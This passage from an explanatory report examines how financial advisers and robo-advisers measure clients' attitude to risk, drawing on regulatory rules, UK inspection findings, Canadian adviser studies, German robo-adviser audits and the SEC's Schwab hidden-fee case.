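Each step can fail. The questions may measure Anna's attitude badly. The adviser may ignore her answers, or choose the product that pays him the most. The record may do more to protect the firm in a dispute than to help Anna.

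The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, explained in its report *Assessing suitability* (2011) that its rules required a firm to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its advice was suitable. If nothing the firm could offer suited the client, it should recommend nothing. But the firm could rely on what clients told it unless it knew that the information was manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

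This last rule leaves room for the errors described in earlier sections. If Anna scores 28 instead of 25 because the firm listed the boldest options first, nothing in her file looks manifestly wrong, and her adviser may treat her as an aggressive investor. The firm must ask with reasonable care and act sensibly on the answer, but it doesn't have to show that Anna would give the same answer next month.

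### American, European and British rules

FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. Brokers must use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, finances, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* does not allow them to disclaim this responsibility.

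However, FINRA does not apply its rule to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, which has governed brokers' advice to ordinary households since 2020. That regulation keeps the duty to learn the customer's profile and also bars brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's. Most robo-advisers are registered as investment advisers, not brokers, and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a general obligation to act in the client's interest.

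The European Union's main law on this duty is MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since 2018. It requires firms to ask clients about their knowledge and experience, their finances (including ability to bear losses) and their goals (including risk tolerance). ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, also warns firms in its guidelines not to rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments.

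British rules grew out of EU law and cover much the same ground. In its guidance page *Assessing suitability*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, tells advisers to find out about a client's finances, objectives, attitude to risk, capacity for loss, and knowledge and experience. The page also covers "insistent clients", who want to act against advice. The duty limits what Carla's adviser may recommend, but if he recommended some stocks and she still wanted none, he could carry out her wishes after explaining the risks and making clear that she was going against his advice.

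### A failed reform and a move towards asking less

EU lawmakers tried to change MiFID II's suitability rules but failed in 2026, so the rules remain as they were. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a package called the Retail Investment Strategy. One of its laws would have amended MiFID II and several related directives, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Retail investment strategy council and parliament agree on package to empower consumers* (2025). The Parliament rejected that law by 15 votes on 12 November 2026, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from the political group whose member led the negotiations. The Parliament passed a companion law on simpler product information.

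The vote was a surprise because approval had seemed a formality. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* reports that members objected to both too much bureaucracy and too little protection. Social Democrats, including Austria's SPÖ (2026), voted against the compromise because they thought it did not put protecting small investors first.

The rejected law would have made advisers recommend cost-effective products. According to Elvinger Hoss' *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*, advisers would also no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience before recommending simple, diversified, low-cost products. Being wrong about a client's knowledge does less harm if the product is safe enough for most people.

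The UK has moved in a similar direction. In December 2025 the FCA published rules for "targeted support", to take effect in April 2026. A firm can suggest a ready-made option to a group of people with similar circumstances, such as savers with large sums in cash, without fully assessing each person. This could reach people who would never pay for individual advice. But Carla and a bolder saver of the same age and wealth might get the same suggestion, because they differ in their attitude to risk, which nobody asked about.

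A regulated firm's existing duties still apply when it uses AI. ESMA told investment firms in 2024 that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI tools, and FINRA reminded brokers that year that its rules cover generative AI like any other technology. Those duties come with regulated investment services, and an AI agent that books flights has no comparable legal duty to find out whether its user minds a long layover.

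### What inspectors found in the questionnaires

For its 2011 report, the FSA examined 11 risk-profiling tools, including questionnaires that firms had designed or bought. Nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results in some circumstances. The inspectors reached this finding by considering how the tools would treat different kinds of customer. They did not examine the psychological theory behind the tools or retest customers, so the finding doesn't show how many people got a wrong score.

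Some of the questions would have worked poorly for anyone. One asked when customers needed to get their money back "or start receiving an income from it", although many people want income now and their capital back much later. Another asked whether they liked placing some of their money in risky investments, without saying how much money or how much risk. A third offered a choice between a 5% average return with very little risk of loss, a 10% average return with possible losses of 15% in a year, and a mixture of the two. The FSA thought this third question assumed too much financial and mathematical skill.

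Some questionnaires also scored the answer "neither yes or no" as a moderate attitude to risk. But people may pick a middle option because they don't understand the question, have never invested, or dislike all the choices. Anna gave the middle answer to all three of her questions about risk, so she could have scored 25 because she was a moderate investor or because she had no idea how to answer.

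The FSA also found tools in which changing any one answer could move a customer into a higher category, as would happen to Anna if she said she would buy after a fall. Other tools merged attitude to risk with age and time horizon, so customers could miss out on suitable categories just because they were too young or investing for too short a time. One firm had a category with no stocks, and the next one up allowed more than half the money to go into stocks, so neither suited a customer who wanted 25%.

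Firms could have caught some of these errors by describing the result to the customer and asking whether it was right. But many used descriptions too vague for customers to judge, such as "reasonable" or "moderate variation". Some category names, such as "realistic" or "motivated", were flattering and could attract customers for reasons unrelated to risk.

The report's most quoted figure comes from customer files rather than from the tools. Of 366 files that the regulator had judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010, 199 (54%) failed because the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. The figure does not show how much advice was unsuitable overall, because the FSA does not say how many files passed, and some of its reviews had concentrated on firms or products that it considered risky. It also does not separate advisers who measured attitude badly from those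 who ignored what they had measured.

### Answers that advisers heard and ignored

Customer files contain only what the adviser wrote down, so to find out what happens in meetings, the regulator had people visit six large banks and building societies, posing as customers with a lump sum to invest. The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports on 231 of these visits. In 11% the advice was unsuitable, and in another 15% the adviser had not collected enough information to know whether it was suitable.

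In 15% of visits, the regulator had concerns about the level of risk. One adviser asked a customer whether she worried about money more than her friends did. She said that she never discussed money with people and told him to put "in between" because she had no idea. He accepted this without comment and recommended a fund that was too risky for her. Someone who later read only her questionnaire would have taken her for a moderate investor.

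Another customer said she wanted safety and did "not want to risk" her money. The firm's tool rated her as medium risk, and the adviser followed the rating and recommended a medium-risk portfolio without mentioning the contradiction.

Advisers also ignored plain facts. One customer had about £9,000 of credit card debt and was making only the minimum payments. Paying it off would probably have earned him more than any investment, at no risk, but the adviser recommended a fund. Another wanted her money back in three years to help her son buy a house. Her adviser tried to persuade her to wait longer, then recommended a product meant for at least five years. Most visits by customers who needed their money within three or four years ended in unsuitable advice. More questions would not have helped these customers, because their advisers already had the information that ruled the product out.

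The FSA suspected that pay was part of the reason. Some advisers had everything they needed to choose well, yet recommended an investment when a savings account would have been better, in some cases against their own firm's guidelines. The FSA could not prove from its visits that these advisers did it for money. But advisers who were merely bad at listening should sometimes have recommended a savings account to someone who needed an investment, whereas the report describes a clear tendency towards investments.

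### Why a later review found most advice suitable

Results looked much better four years later. For *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017), the FCA examined 1,142 pieces of advice on pensions and investments that 656 firms had given in 2015. It rated 93.1% suitable (95% interval 91.2% to 94.7%), 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear. A statistician helped design the sample, and the FCA chose firms at random within size groups, so these results, unlike the earlier ones, represent the whole sector.

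Some of the improvement is probably real. From the end of 2012, the UK banned commissions on investment advice and required advisers to have better qualifications, and the FCA credits these reforms. But nobody measured the sector the same way before and after. The FSA's 54% is a share of failures, not of all advice, so it doesn't contradict the 93%. Seven percent of advice could fail, with half of those failures concerning risk. Poor risk profiling was still one of the two main problems the FCA found in 2017.

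The results from the bank visits are easier to compare, since 26% of those customers received poor advice by the FSA's definition, against about 7% in 2017. But the visits covered six banks and building societies and one kind of customer, while the 2017 review covered hundreds of advisory firms. The evidence also differed, because the 2017 reviewers worked from files and asked whether the recommended solution suited the customer. If an adviser had recorded "medium risk" for the woman who hadn't a clue, and nothing else in her file contradicted it, a medium-risk fund could have passed.

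The 2017 review is therefore good evidence that most advice matched the client's file, but weaker evidence that the file described the client accurately. In the American survey described earlier, 41% of people chose a different statement about risk two years later. Anna might likewise tick "average" one year and "above average" the next. An adviser could recommend a moderate portfolio based on the first answer and a riskier one based on the second, and a reviewer could reasonably pass both files.

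An average for the whole sector can also hide areas where advice is poor. The FCA's *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* describes a later check on 18 firms that had advised 48,248 people on whether to give up a defined benefit pension, which guarantees an income for life. Less than half of the advice the FCA reviewed was suitable. The FCA had targeted these firms, so the figure doesn't represent the market, but their clients were making one of the largest financial decisions of their lives.

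When a client complains, a signed questionnaire marked "medium risk" also helps the firm show that it took reasonable steps, even if the client didn't understand the question. None of the reviews measured how often firms use records this way, so this is the least documented of the four failures. It nearly happened to the customer who wanted to help her son. Her adviser told her that he would "have to technically recommend" five years, then offered "three to five years" when she refused to wait. His wording seems to have reflected what the firm could justify more than when she needed the money.

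### Who decides how much risk a client takes

Canadian law requires advisers to make suitable recommendations, and the Canadian records described in the previous section cover portfolios after advisers had questioned their clients. Yet the client characteristics that Foerster and colleagues could observe explained only 12% of the variation in stock holdings.

The adviser's identity alone explained 22%. Adding it to client characteristics raised the share explained from 12% to 30%. Advisers a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking put clients with the same characteristics about 20 percentage points more into stocks than those a quarter of the way from the bottom, which for Anna would be $40,000.

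Foerster and colleagues tested whether bold clients simply choose bold advisers by following clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or left the business. These clients had not gone looking for someone who shared their tastes, yet their portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. In the study's 2014 draft, stable differences between these clients explained about 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised that to about 45%, so those differences don't account for the adviser's influence.

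The draft also identifies some sources of that influence. Many advisers had accounts at their own firm, so the researchers could see how they invested their own money. An adviser who held 10 percentage points more in stocks put clients about 2.5 points more into stocks, after allowing for the clients' characteristics. This was the strongest predictor the researchers found, though together with the adviser's age and sex it explained only about 15% of the differences between advisers. Advisers aged 60 or over also chose portfolios with about 10 percentage points more in stocks than the youngest advisers. The researchers suggest this may be because stock funds pay higher commissions, or because advisers near the end of their careers worry less about their reputation.

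Clients paid about 2.5% of their assets a year for this service, 1.5 percentage points more than for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of stocks and bonds based on the investor's expected retirement date. If Anna's $200,000 grew by 5% a year after the cheaper fund's fees, she would have about $359,000 after 12 years. With the adviser's higher fees, it would grow by 3.5% a year, to about $302,000. She would have about $57,000 less, in exchange for advice that depended more on who her adviser was than on her answers on the form.

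Advisers may still earn some of that money by persuading cautious people to invest at all. In 2001, new licensing rules everywhere in Canada except Quebec made advisers harder to find. The 2014 draft compares Quebec with the other provinces and estimates that having an adviser raised a household's stock share by 30 percentage points. If stocks earn an excess return of 6%, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year to expected returns, about as much as the extra fees the draft calculated. However, this extra return is compensation for extra risk. It benefits people who wanted that risk but had been too nervous or uninformed to take it, while someone like Carla might not consider it a benefit.

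### Mistaken belief or conflict of interest

Commissions don't seem to be the main reason for costly financial advice, because advisers also buy costly funds with their own money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and almost 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers bought much the same kinds of funds for themselves as their clients held. Their funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, slightly more than the 2.35% for their clients' funds. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than market benchmarks with similar risk.

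Both groups also tended to buy funds that had recently done well, and put almost all their money into actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believe in these strategies, despite the evidence against them.

Advisers don't seem to buy bad funds just to be able to tell clients that they own them too. In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at more than 400 advisers who had stopped advising, most of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. These former advisers still favoured expensive, actively managed funds and traded even more than before, although they no longer had clients to impress. The researchers also calculated that working advisers would have earned about 0.75% a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. An adviser who bought bad funds only for show would have no reason to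 choose even worse ones than his clients held.

These tests make deliberate deception an unlikely explanation for most of the advice, but they don't show where the advisers' beliefs came from. An adviser who earns commissions from active funds for ten years has a motive to believe in them, and may keep the belief after the commissions stop. Conflicts of interest also remain. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests.

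Banning commissions removes a reason to give bad advice knowingly, but does little about an adviser who would choose the same funds for his own pension. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education or screening of advisers instead. An adviser who owns what he recommends is probably sincere, but his investments may not suit Anna, because they reflect his own goals and attitude to risk.

### What better questions could cure

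Better elicitation could help most with bad measurement. Firms can split double-barrelled questions in two, treat "don't know" as a missing answer, and ask several questions about the same attitude. They can also show clients the result in money terms and ask whether it looks right. One adviser in the bank visits did this well, working through examples based on the sum the customer wanted to invest and comparing the new product's risk with that of the customer's existing savings.

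The visits give a rough idea of how much this might help. Advisers gave poor advice in 26% of visits, and in more than half of those (15% of all visits) they hadn't asked enough to know what was suitable. They would have needed to ask more to give good advice, but that might not have been enough, since some might have ignored the answers.

When advisers ignore information they already have, asking better questions helps only if someone has to act on the answers. The FSA praised a tool that asked about each topic more than once and alerted the adviser to conflicting answers so that he could discuss them with the customer. A similar check might have helped the woman who wanted safety and got a medium-risk portfolio, but not the woman with the three-year deadline, because her adviser had already understood her.

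Conflicts of interest and mistaken beliefs need other remedies. An adviser with a sales target could use better information about Anna to sell to her more effectively. Records would be more useful to clients if they included the exact questions, the order of the options and what the client said while answering. An inspector could then see that a "medium" answer had been a guess. Inspectors could also test the system that gives the advice. A later section describes a proposal to measure how much an AI model's advice changes when clients answer the same question again.

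How much an error in measurement costs depends on its size. Under the Merton-Samuelson model, the yearly cost of holding the wrong share in stocks, as a fraction of the portfolio, is:

cost = ½ × risk aversion × variance × (actual share − right share)²

This is the guaranteed return an investor would give up to hold the right portfolio instead. Suppose Anna's right share is 60%, which corresponds to a risk aversion of about 2.6 under the earlier market assumptions.

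| What goes wrong | Yearly cost | On $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in stocks instead of 60% | 0.17% | About $340 |
| 95% in stocks instead of 60% | 0.52% | About $1,000 |
| The extra fees in the Canadian study | 1.5% | $3,000 |

On these figures, the extra fees cost Anna about three times as much as being put in the aggressive portfolio by mistake. A regulator might therefore help typical clients more by lowering fees than by improving questionnaires.

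But the cost of a mismatch grows with the square of the error, so it is much higher for people far from the average, such as a cautious client whose adviser puts everything in stocks. The formula also assumes clients stay invested through a crash. If a portfolio is so risky that its owner sells at the bottom, as David did, a single bad measurement could cost more than many years of fees.

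## What robo-advisers did with the answers

A robo-adviser's client fills in a questionnaire online. The software turns the answers into a score, uses the score to pick a model portfolio and buys the funds. Most services then rebalance automatically, trading whenever the portfolio drifts too far from its target. The software applies the same rule to everybody, so two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, whereas a human adviser can disregard an answer, as several did in the British bank visits.

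The answers affect a portfolio for years because the software keeps rebalancing it to the original mix. Suppose Anna says on the questionnaire that she would do nothing after a fall in stocks, and the service therefore puts 60% of her $200,000, or $120,000, into stocks. If stocks lose half their value and the rest stays flat, she has $60,000 in stocks out of $140,000, or 43%. To get back to 60%, the software buys another $24,000 of stocks, even though Anna said she would do nothing.

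A fixed rule passes any bias in the questions on to every client, including the effect of option order that Yan and colleagues measured. But it is much easier to inspect than a human adviser's judgement. The FSA had to send people into banks to pose as customers, whereas a researcher can test a robo-adviser with a program that fills in the questionnaire thousands of times, changing one answer at a time, and records each result.

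### Auditing the rule from outside

Tertilt and Scholz tested 13 services this way between April and June 2016, seven in Germany, three in the UK and three in the US. According to Ross's summary, *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (2019), they sorted the questions into 35 kinds under general information, risk tolerance and risk capacity. The services asked fewer questions on average than human advisers, and some of their questions were not used to assess the client's risk profile. Most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well the answers to related questions agree and tends to be lower for short forms.

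*Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor* (Scherer and Lehner, 2022) reports a larger audit of 16 services that managed roughly three-quarters of the money in the German robo-advice market. In June 2021, Scherer and Lehner ran scripts on the services and collected about 243,000 combinations of answers, with the portfolio each one produced. All 16 asked how much the client wanted to invest, 15 asked about time horizon and 14 about acceptable fluctuations in value. Only three asked how the client would react to a loss.

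For each service, Scherer and Lehner fitted a regression that predicted the recommended stock share from all the answers. They then randomly shuffled the answers to one question and measured how much worse the prediction became. Tertilt and Scholz had correlated each question with the recommendation separately, using only some of the possible combinations of answers. In such a partial sample, the answers to two questions can be correlated by chance, so a question that has no effect on the recommendation may seem to matter.

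The most influential question was about risk aversion at 12 of the 16 services, experience at three, and the client's goal at one. The rules varied widely, as these five services show. "Stocks" here includes other risky assets, such as commodities and property.

| Service | Items in the questionnaire | Most influential item | Variation in stock share it explained | Lowest and highest stock share |
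|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginmon | 8 | Risk aversion | 100% | 8% to 92% |
| Scalable Capital | 7 | Risk aversion | 89% | 9% to 79% |
| Zeedin | 8 | Goal | 77% | 19% to 82% |
| Growney | 6 | Risk aversion | 35% | 30% to 100% |
| Quirion | 9 | Experience | 25% | 10% to 100% |

At Ginmon, seven of the eight items had no effect on the portfolio. Firms may have other reasons to ask, since EU law requires them to find out about a client's knowledge and experience. But a client who carefully answers a question about income probably assumes that the answer will affect the portfolio.

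Scalable Capital, the largest service in the sample, seems to have given little weight to a client's time horizon. Scherer and Lehner's estimates imply that moving from the lowest to the highest acceptable fluctuation raised the stock share by about 56 percentage points, while moving from the shortest to the longest time horizon raised it by about 1.4 points. Ben, who is bold but needs his money in two years, would have got nearly the same portfolio there as an equally bold client with decades to wait.

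On average, the regressions explained 82% of the variation in the share of stocks that German robo-advisers recommended. In Canada, the characteristics of human advisers' clients explained 12%. Robo-advisers clearly respond to clients' answers, but the two figures aren't comparable. The Canadian figure comes from real people, about half of whom called their risk tolerance moderate, whereas the German figure comes from scripts that tried every combination of answers, including extreme ones that few people would choose. Widely spread answers make any rule look more responsive. The 82% also isn't evidence of validity, because the scripts' answers didn't reflect any person's preferences.

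Scherer and Lehner find little support in theory for giving inexperienced people fewer stocks, and suspect that firms do it to satisfy regulators. Under ESMA's guidelines, firms should look out for contradictions, such as a client with little knowledge and an aggressive attitude to risk, and contact the client to resolve them. A scoring rule instead handles the contradiction by lowering the client's stock share.

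Scherer and Lehner mainly object that the services ignore most of the differences between investors that matter in economic theory. For example, a cautious young civil servant might have $20,000 to invest and future salary worth $180,000 today. Her job is so secure that the salary resembles a government bond. Even if she put all $20,000 into stocks, they would make up only 10% of her total wealth, so an all-stock portfolio could suit her. None of the 16 services collected enough information to work this out. Scherer and Lehner believe that firms know the theory but prefer portfolios that are familiar to clients and would be easy to defend in court. This is plausible, but they infer the firms' motives from the portfolios, without direct evidence.

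### The same client at different firms

Automation removes differences between advisers within a firm, but not between firms. The research company Cerulli Associates compared seven services' recommendations for the same hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement, and the share in stocks ranged from 51% to 90%, according to the 2016 FINRA report excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*. Under the Merton-Samuelson rule, with the earlier market assumptions, those shares correspond to risk aversions of 3.0 and 1.7, respectively. Choosing a different service could therefore change this worker's portfolio as much as a large change in attitude toward risk would.

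In the German audit, the most risk-tolerant client possible would have had 63% in risky assets at one service and 100% at five others. Twelve of the 16 services offered ten portfolios or fewer. One offered only three, so it could do little with clients' answers except sort them into those three. Carla, who wants no stocks, could have got that at only one of the 16. FINRA's *Investor Alert* on automated tools warns that the questions may be "designed to fit you into the tool's predetermined options".

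Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because firms have different forecasts for stocks, and a firm that expects higher returns should recommend more stocks to everyone. But a client can't tell from her answers whether her 90% stock allocation reflects her own willingness to take risks or the firm's optimism.

### Who gained

Although the rules were crude, many investors did better with a robo-adviser than they had alone. The largest study, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), covers Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid in which software builds the plan and a human adviser explains it. It draws on records for 82,526 people who had managed their own investments until they signed up between 2015 and 2017. Their average age was 63, and the median investor had about $282,000 invested.

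The service asked about goals, risk tolerance, time horizon and personal circumstances, then assigned each client to one of five glide paths, which are schedules for changing the mix of investments over time. The human adviser could adjust the plan within set limits. Once the client accepted it, the software made the trades and checked the portfolio every quarter.

| Share of the average client's investments | Before | After |
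|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 47% | 83% |
| International funds | 10% | 32% |
| Stocks | 54% | 59% |
| Bonds | 24% | 40% |
| Cash and money market funds | 22% | 1% |

Rossi and Utkus measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe asset, divided by the portfolio's volatility. In the six months before people signed up, their ratio was on average 0.014 below that of the US stock market. In the six months after, it was 0.115 above. Most of the improvement came from lower risk, not higher returns. People who had held a lot of cash or traded heavily gained more than others, while those who already owned mostly index funds gained less.

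Lower costs don't explain the improvement. The funds' average expenses fell from 0.19% to 0.09% a year, but most clients also began paying an advisory fee of 0.30%, so their total cost rose to 0.39%. These investors already held low-cost funds. Someone moving from the Canadian advisers described earlier, who cost about 2.5% a year, would save over two percentage points, or about $4,200 a year on Anna's $200,000.

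An Indian study also found a benefit, but a narrower one. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examined a brokerage's tool that suggested better combinations of individual stocks and traded only when the client logged in and used it. According to *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024), the tool helped people who had owned too few stocks by getting them to hold more, but it did not help those who were already diversified.

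Users of the Indian tool also showed fewer trading biases, according to *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026). They were less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. They also chased recent trends less and were less likely to sell a stock just because it was among the best or worst in their portfolio.

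### When investors could ignore the robot

Bianchi and Brière's own study concerns a French service that left the final decision to investors. From August 2017, a large asset manager offered automated advice to employees with workplace savings plans. Employees answered questions about their risk aversion, financial knowledge, age and time horizon, and the robot then proposed a portfolio of funds already in the plan. If the portfolio later drifted too far from its target, the robot emailed a suggested correction, which the employee could ignore.

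People who choose a robo-adviser may differ from those who don't, so Bianchi and Brière compared the 14,635 employees who took the service by November 2018 with a sample of 20,000 who started the process but then declined. They also worked out when the robo-adviser would have emailed alerts to the people who declined. After an alert, users moved 4 to 5 percentage points closer to their target stock share than the comparison group did. The average gap at the time of an alert was 6.2 points, so the emails closed most of it.

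Users' returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to the comparison group, a surprisingly large effect given an average return of 3%. Users also raised their stock share by 3 points, but with an excess return of 6% this would add only about 0.2 points a year. Bianchi and Brière attribute about half of the gain to how users rebalanced over time. They get a similar figure when they estimate expected returns from each portfolio's risks and let the rewards for those risks vary from month to month. When they hold the rewards constant, the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 point. The lower range seems a safer guide to what an investor could expect in another period.

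Leaving people in control cost them very little on average. Users would have earned about 0.025% more a year, or €9 on the average account of €34,811, if the robot had made every correction itself. But they were significantly less likely to follow its advice when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020. That matters for clients like David, who sold everything in a crash, because a few refusals could have been very expensive even though the average loss across all users and months was small.

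Both of these large studies had an author who worked at the firm that supplied the data, Utkus at Vanguard and Brière at Amundi. Researchers would probably have no data to study without such ties, but these ties make independent experiments more valuable.

Lambrecht and colleagues ran a ten-week experiment in 2022. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, measured their attitude to risk with a single choice among five lotteries, and invited them to invest an initial £50 in an artificial market. Of these, 742 took part, and a random 100 of them would receive the final value of their portfolio in real money. A control group had no help, a second group got a weekly recommendation, and for a third group the robo-adviser carried out the recommendation unless the person overrode it.

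By the last week, 39% of the control group held only the cash-like asset, which lost 10% a week, compared with 25% of the group with recommendations and 0.4% of the group with automatic investing. After allowing for people's dislike of risk, automatic investing left them better off than the control group by the equivalent of nearly £7.50. Recommendations alone helped less. But in France, automation would have added almost nothing, perhaps because those employees had signed up for advice and the robot's emails were hard to miss.

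### Knowing the client or a good default

These gains could have come from fitting portfolios to people, or merely from giving people sensible portfolios. The British experiment separates the two unusually well because its market was so simple. Each week one of three equally likely outcomes occurred, and £100 in each asset became:

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cash-like) | £90 | £90 | £90 |
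| B | £280 | £10 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 |

Nobody should buy D, because putting £40 in A and £30 each in B and C returns £123, £123 or £42, which beats D every time. Anyone who dislikes risk should also hold B and C in equal amounts, since each does well when the other fails. The robot could give both pieces of advice knowing only that the client disliked risk.

How much to keep in A does depend on the client. With B and C available, the robot recommended keeping 93% in A for a risk aversion of 3, 76% for 0.8 and 19% for 0.2. A client given the wrong portfolio could be worse off than with no robot. By my calculation, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 who got the portfolio meant for 0.8 would lose the equivalent of about 1.1% of their wealth each week, compared with 0.6% if they stayed in A.

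The £7.50 doesn't include such mistakes, because Lambrecht and colleagues defined the best portfolio as the one that fitted each person's lottery choice. Anyone who followed the robot was therefore right by definition. But retests have shown that lottery choices are among the least reliable measures of attitude to risk, so some participants must have received advice that didn't suit them.

Real funds are much less extreme than assets that can lose 90% in a week, so mistakes about attitude usually cost less. Suppose a service asked no questions and put everyone in a cheap, diversified portfolio with 60% in stocks. The Merton-Samuelson cost formula from the previous section gives the yearly cost to people who should hold something else:

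| Right share in stocks | Yearly cost of holding 60% | On $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | $4,000 |
| 40% | 0.25% | $500 |
| 80% | 0.13% | $250 |
| 95% | 0.32% | About $640 |

For most people, the right default would provide nearly all the benefit, and a perfect questionnaire would add a few hundred dollars a year. A real questionnaire would add less because its answers are noisy. Very cautious people are the exception, so a short form that reliably identified just them might be worth more than a long one that ranked everybody else.

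Clients who had no money in stocks before they joined Vanguard's service ended up with about 30% in stocks, while those who had everything in stocks reduced their share by about 30 percentage points. The service also raised stock shares for clients under 55 and lowered them for older ones. It may have overridden what many clients wanted, or corrected portfolios they had neglected. Clients accepted the plan after talking to an adviser, which favours the second explanation, though some may have agreed mainly because a professional recommended it.

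Some evidence suggests that tailoring adds value. In *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski (2024) studied a major American robo-adviser that lowered its minimum account size, which brought in middle-class investors but not poorer ones. They estimate that the new investors benefited moderately, because of features such as glide paths that depend on more than one client characteristic. Middle-aged investors gained three times as much as millennials. But people report their age accurately, so a service can tailor a portfolio to it without measuring anyone's attitude.

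None of these studies gave some investors portfolios based on their answers and gave the rest a single good portfolio regardless of their answers. Such a trial would be cheap to run and would show how much, if anything, the questionnaire is worth to investors.

### What American regulators found

In February 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, issued guidance on how robo-advisers might meet their duty to give suitable advice. The guidance, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), notes that some services built a portfolio from only a client's age, income and financial goals. Some forms left clients no room to explain their answers, and some services gave their employees no way to ask follow-up questions.

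The staff suggested, without making new rules, that firms explain unclear questions with examples or pop-up boxes and tell clients how the service uses their answers. Software could also alert clients to answers that seem to conflict, or flag those answers for a person to review. Such a check would catch Ben's combination of a bold attitude and a two-year deadline. The staff also suggested that firms explain to clients who choose a different portfolio why the recommended one might suit them better.

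SEC examiners later inspected robo-advisers and published their findings in November 2021. Nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021). Firms had failed to test whether their platforms' advice properly accounted for clients' objectives. Many did not contact clients at least once a year to ask whether anything had changed, so a platform could keep rebalancing a portfolio to fit an answer that was years out of date. (A later section describes models of robo-advisers that learn by asking again.) The examiners also looked at the questionnaires and found that some firms "relied on just a few data points to formulate investment advice", as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021).

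"Nearly all" overstates the problems with the questionnaires, because the letters also covered advertising, cybersecurity and registration. A firm with no bad questions could still get one. The examiners' concern about data points is also hard to turn into a standard, because a service can ask for eight items, and so have plenty of data points on file, but use only one.

Better questions could not have fixed the problem in the SEC's case against Schwab. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. The model portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, according to Financial Advisor's *Schwab to Pay $187M to Robo-Advisor Clients Over Hidden Fees*. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

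Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over their disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018, without admitting or denying the findings.

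Anna's $200,000 portfolio would hold between $12,000 and $58,800 in cash. If that cash earned two percentage points less than the investments it replaced, she would lose between $240 and $1,176 a year, even though the service charged no advisory fee. The conflict of interest was in the model portfolio, so she could have lost this money even if she had answered every question perfectly and the software had applied its rule without error. An audit like Scherer and Lehner's might have recorded the cash, but Schwab's internal documents were needed to show its purpose.

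### Why people are coming back into the process

Robo-advisers managed close to $2 trillion by 2025, according to a Statista estimate that Lambrecht and colleagues cite. That total is a poor measure of how well fully automated advice has done, because it depends on which services count as robo-advisers. In early 2019, the largest hybrid service, Vanguard's, managed $115 billion and gave clients access to human advisers. Schwab's service managed $37 billion, and the independent firms Betterment and Wealthfront managed $16 billion and $11 billion.

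Several large firms have since left the robo-adviser business or cut back. J.P. Morgan closed its service in late 2023, and Betterment took over Goldman Sachs' Marcus Invest platform in April 2024, as Morningstar (2025) notes in a review of 16 American services. According to The Wealth Advisor, a J.P. Morgan spokesperson told reporters that the business had not grown large enough or become profitable for many firms, including the bank. Schwab, U.S. Bank and UBS closed or cut back their automated services between 2025 and early 2026, according to Money Digest's *The Real Reason JPMorgan Chase Shut Down Its Robo-Advisor Services*.

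Small accounts are hard to run profitably at a low fee. Scherer and Lehner point out that if an account costs €100 a year to run, a firm has to charge 2% on €5,000 to break even. At Vanguard's 0.30%, the same account would bring in €15. A firm that wants to keep its advertised fee low must therefore attract larger accounts or earn money another way, as Schwab did with its clients' cash.

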